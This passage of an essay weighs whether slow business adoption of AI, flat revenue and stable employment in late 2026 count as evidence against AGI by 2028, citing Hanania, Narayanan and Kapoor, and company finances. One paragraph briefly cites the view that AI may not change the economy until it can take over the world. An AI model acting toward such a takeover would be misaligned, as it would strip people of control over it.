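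Even this growth has slowed. Anthropic's sales grew 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. OpenAI's annual sales rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before, and its results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Falling prices explain part of the slowdown. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI made one fivefold price cut in July, and that the price of processing text with AI has dropped 97% since the end of 2024. A customer who uses twice as much at a third of the price spends a third less, so revenue can stay flat while use grows quickly.

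### Hanania's puzzle

The missing growth and job losses that puzzle Hanania can be turned into an argument about what AI can do:

1. If AI could do most desk work as well as skilled people and far more cheaply, firms would make a lot of money by using it in place of staff.
2. Firms compete, so those that did so would grow and the others would have to follow.
3. Growth and employment would then change visibly.
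4. They have hardly changed.
5. So AI can't yet do most desk work as well as skilled people.

The pace of adoption deserves to be taken more seriously than people in the AI industry tend to take it. Hanania prefers market indicators to capability curves, and they have one advantage, because a developer can train a model for a benchmark but can't train it to raise national income unless it is useful. Narayanan suggests that people who deploy AI without much success may know something about its limits that the industry doesn't. When his group tested models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

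The argument works well for today's models. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Thompson quotes, says AI still can't fully do any job that existed in 2022, "not even translator". Most forecasters with short timelines would accept that. They disagree with Hanania about what models will do in 2028, and a survey of how firms use the models of early 2026 provides little evidence about that.

Translation shows how hard it is to infer AI's ability from employment. Narayanan says AI was close to human quality at translation almost a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. This could mean that the machines weren't that good, or that they were good but cheaper translation raised demand enough to preserve jobs. The employment facts are also uncertain, because in their 2025 essay he and Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

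The second premise also assumes that competition works fast. Competition took decades to electrify factories, though their owners wanted profits as much as anyone does now. Hanania's puzzle will get harder to answer with each year that models improve and the economy doesn't. In December 2026 the most capable agents are only months old, so it is still reasonable to reply that firms need more time.

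### Hiring a whole worker

People who expect AGI soon can reply that it would be easier to adopt than the electric motor. When motors replaced engines, nobody knew how to run a factory full of small motors. AGI would replace a worker, and offices already have the files, email accounts and managers that a worker needs. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human ability. If it does, firms won't need people to fill gaps in what AI can do.

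Narayanan has heard the phrase "drop-in replacement" before and points out that dropping an electric motor into a steam factory was precisely what failed. But that shows only that a replacement for one part of a system may need a new system around it. The more of the job AI can do, the weaker the comparison becomes. Some barriers would still remain:

| What slows adoption | With an assistant | With a system that can do the whole job |
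|---|---|---|
| Reorganising work | Staff must learn what to hand over | It can take over an existing role |
| Checking | Someone reviews most of the output | About as much as for a new employee |
| Knowledge nobody wrote down | Colleagues supply it | It has to learn it, as a recruit does |
| Liability and regulation | A professional remains responsible | Hardly any easier, and possibly harder |

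Laws that allow only doctors to prescribe drugs apply however good the machine is. Firms may also want years of evidence before they stop checking work that could bankrupt them. So the claim that AGI's effects will lag behind AGI looks right, but predicting a lag of decades seems too confident for work with few legal barriers, such as programming or marketing. In the past, people had to reorganise work around new technology themselves. If AI can also redesign procedures and train staff, part of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could shrink.

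### Can slow customers delay AGI?

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts two views of where AI progress happens. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on a back-and-forth between research and real use. If they are right, slow adoption would delay AGI itself, because developers would lack either money or experience from real use.

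According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its services, while much of its computing bill is fixed, and the company has warned investors that slower growth could strain its finances.

A rough calculation suggests that the strain wouldn't come soon. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale added $81.3 billion. If its sales stayed at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year, they would nearly cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due by September 2027. If those payments then rose to $166 billion a year, the total shortfall up to the end of 2028 would be about $125 billion, leaving Anthropic roughly $100 billion for salaries and everything else. It might well cut its research before it ran out of money, but this would matter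 within the window only if sales stopped growing almost immediately.

OpenAI is more exposed. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, so the $11 billion it had raised so far in its latest funding round would cover about three months of losses at that rate. If its sales stay flat through 2027 and investors lose patience, it will have to slow down. But Google and Meta can pay for their research from advertising, so a bad year for OpenAI wouldn't stop the whole field.

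Learning from use is the more serious constraint, but it affects some milestones much more than others. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of improvement needed more driving on real roads, and safety limited how much driving developers could do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same slow progress in other work where mistakes have serious consequences and much of the knowledge is not written down. Firms may also refuse to share their records, and developers would then have to learn one industry, or sometimes one firm, at a time.

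AI research avoids most of these delays because AI developers use their own products. In September, more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code came from Claude, while three-quarters of American businesses weren't using AI. Anthropic can also let an agent run an experiment without approval from an outside organisation such as a hospital. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore has almost no bearing on whether a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.

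Slow adoption matters more for AGI in the full sense, if models can learn some of the missing skills only by doing real work. theahura thinks developers can avoid waiting for customers by paying people to record themselves doing a job and training on the recordings. That should work for jobs where a recording captures what matters. It would work less well for a manager whose decisions take a year to judge, because the recording would end before anyone knew which ones were best.

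### The year before AGI

If the share of American businesses using AI keeps growing by 0.7 percentage points a month, it will be about 35% in December 2027. That holds whether AGI arrives in December 2028 or is twenty years away, so we can't use the Census Bureau's headline figure to distinguish between the two.

Growth and employment figures might not give early warning of AGI if events unfold inside one laboratory, as in *AI 2027*. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a review of the economist's work, goes further and suggests that AI may not transform the economy much until it can take over the world. On the opposite view, AI becomes economically important step by step, and AGI comes at the end of a period of obvious disruption. If so, the absence of such disruption in late 2026 would be real evidence against AGI by 2028.

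As an invented example, suppose someone gives AGI by the end of 2028 a 20% chance before looking at the economy, and thinks a quiet economy in 2026 is 95% likely if AGI is further off. If she thinks AGI could emerge from a laboratory with little warning, she might give a quiet economy an 80% chance even with AGI two years away. Seeing a quiet economy should then lower her estimate to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.76), or about 17%. If she instead expects economic disruption to come before AGI, she might replace that 80% with 30%, and her estimate should fall to about 7%. Sensible people can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same statistics, depending on whether they expect disruption before AGI.

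Narrower figures would be more informative, such as how often firms accept an agent's finished work without checking it, which surveys of "use" don't measure. Hiring at the AI companies would also be useful evidence. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September, to some 5,300. Many of the new staff may sell software rather than do research, and researchers can become more valuable right up until AI replaces them. But if Anthropic were still competing hard for ordinary researchers in late 2027, it would be hard to believe that it would rather keep its models than its staff.

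The gap between the growth of code and the growth of releases is a third figure to watch. If releases began to rise as fast as code, without more people to decide what to build and check the results, AI would be taking over the parts of the job that humans have so far done.
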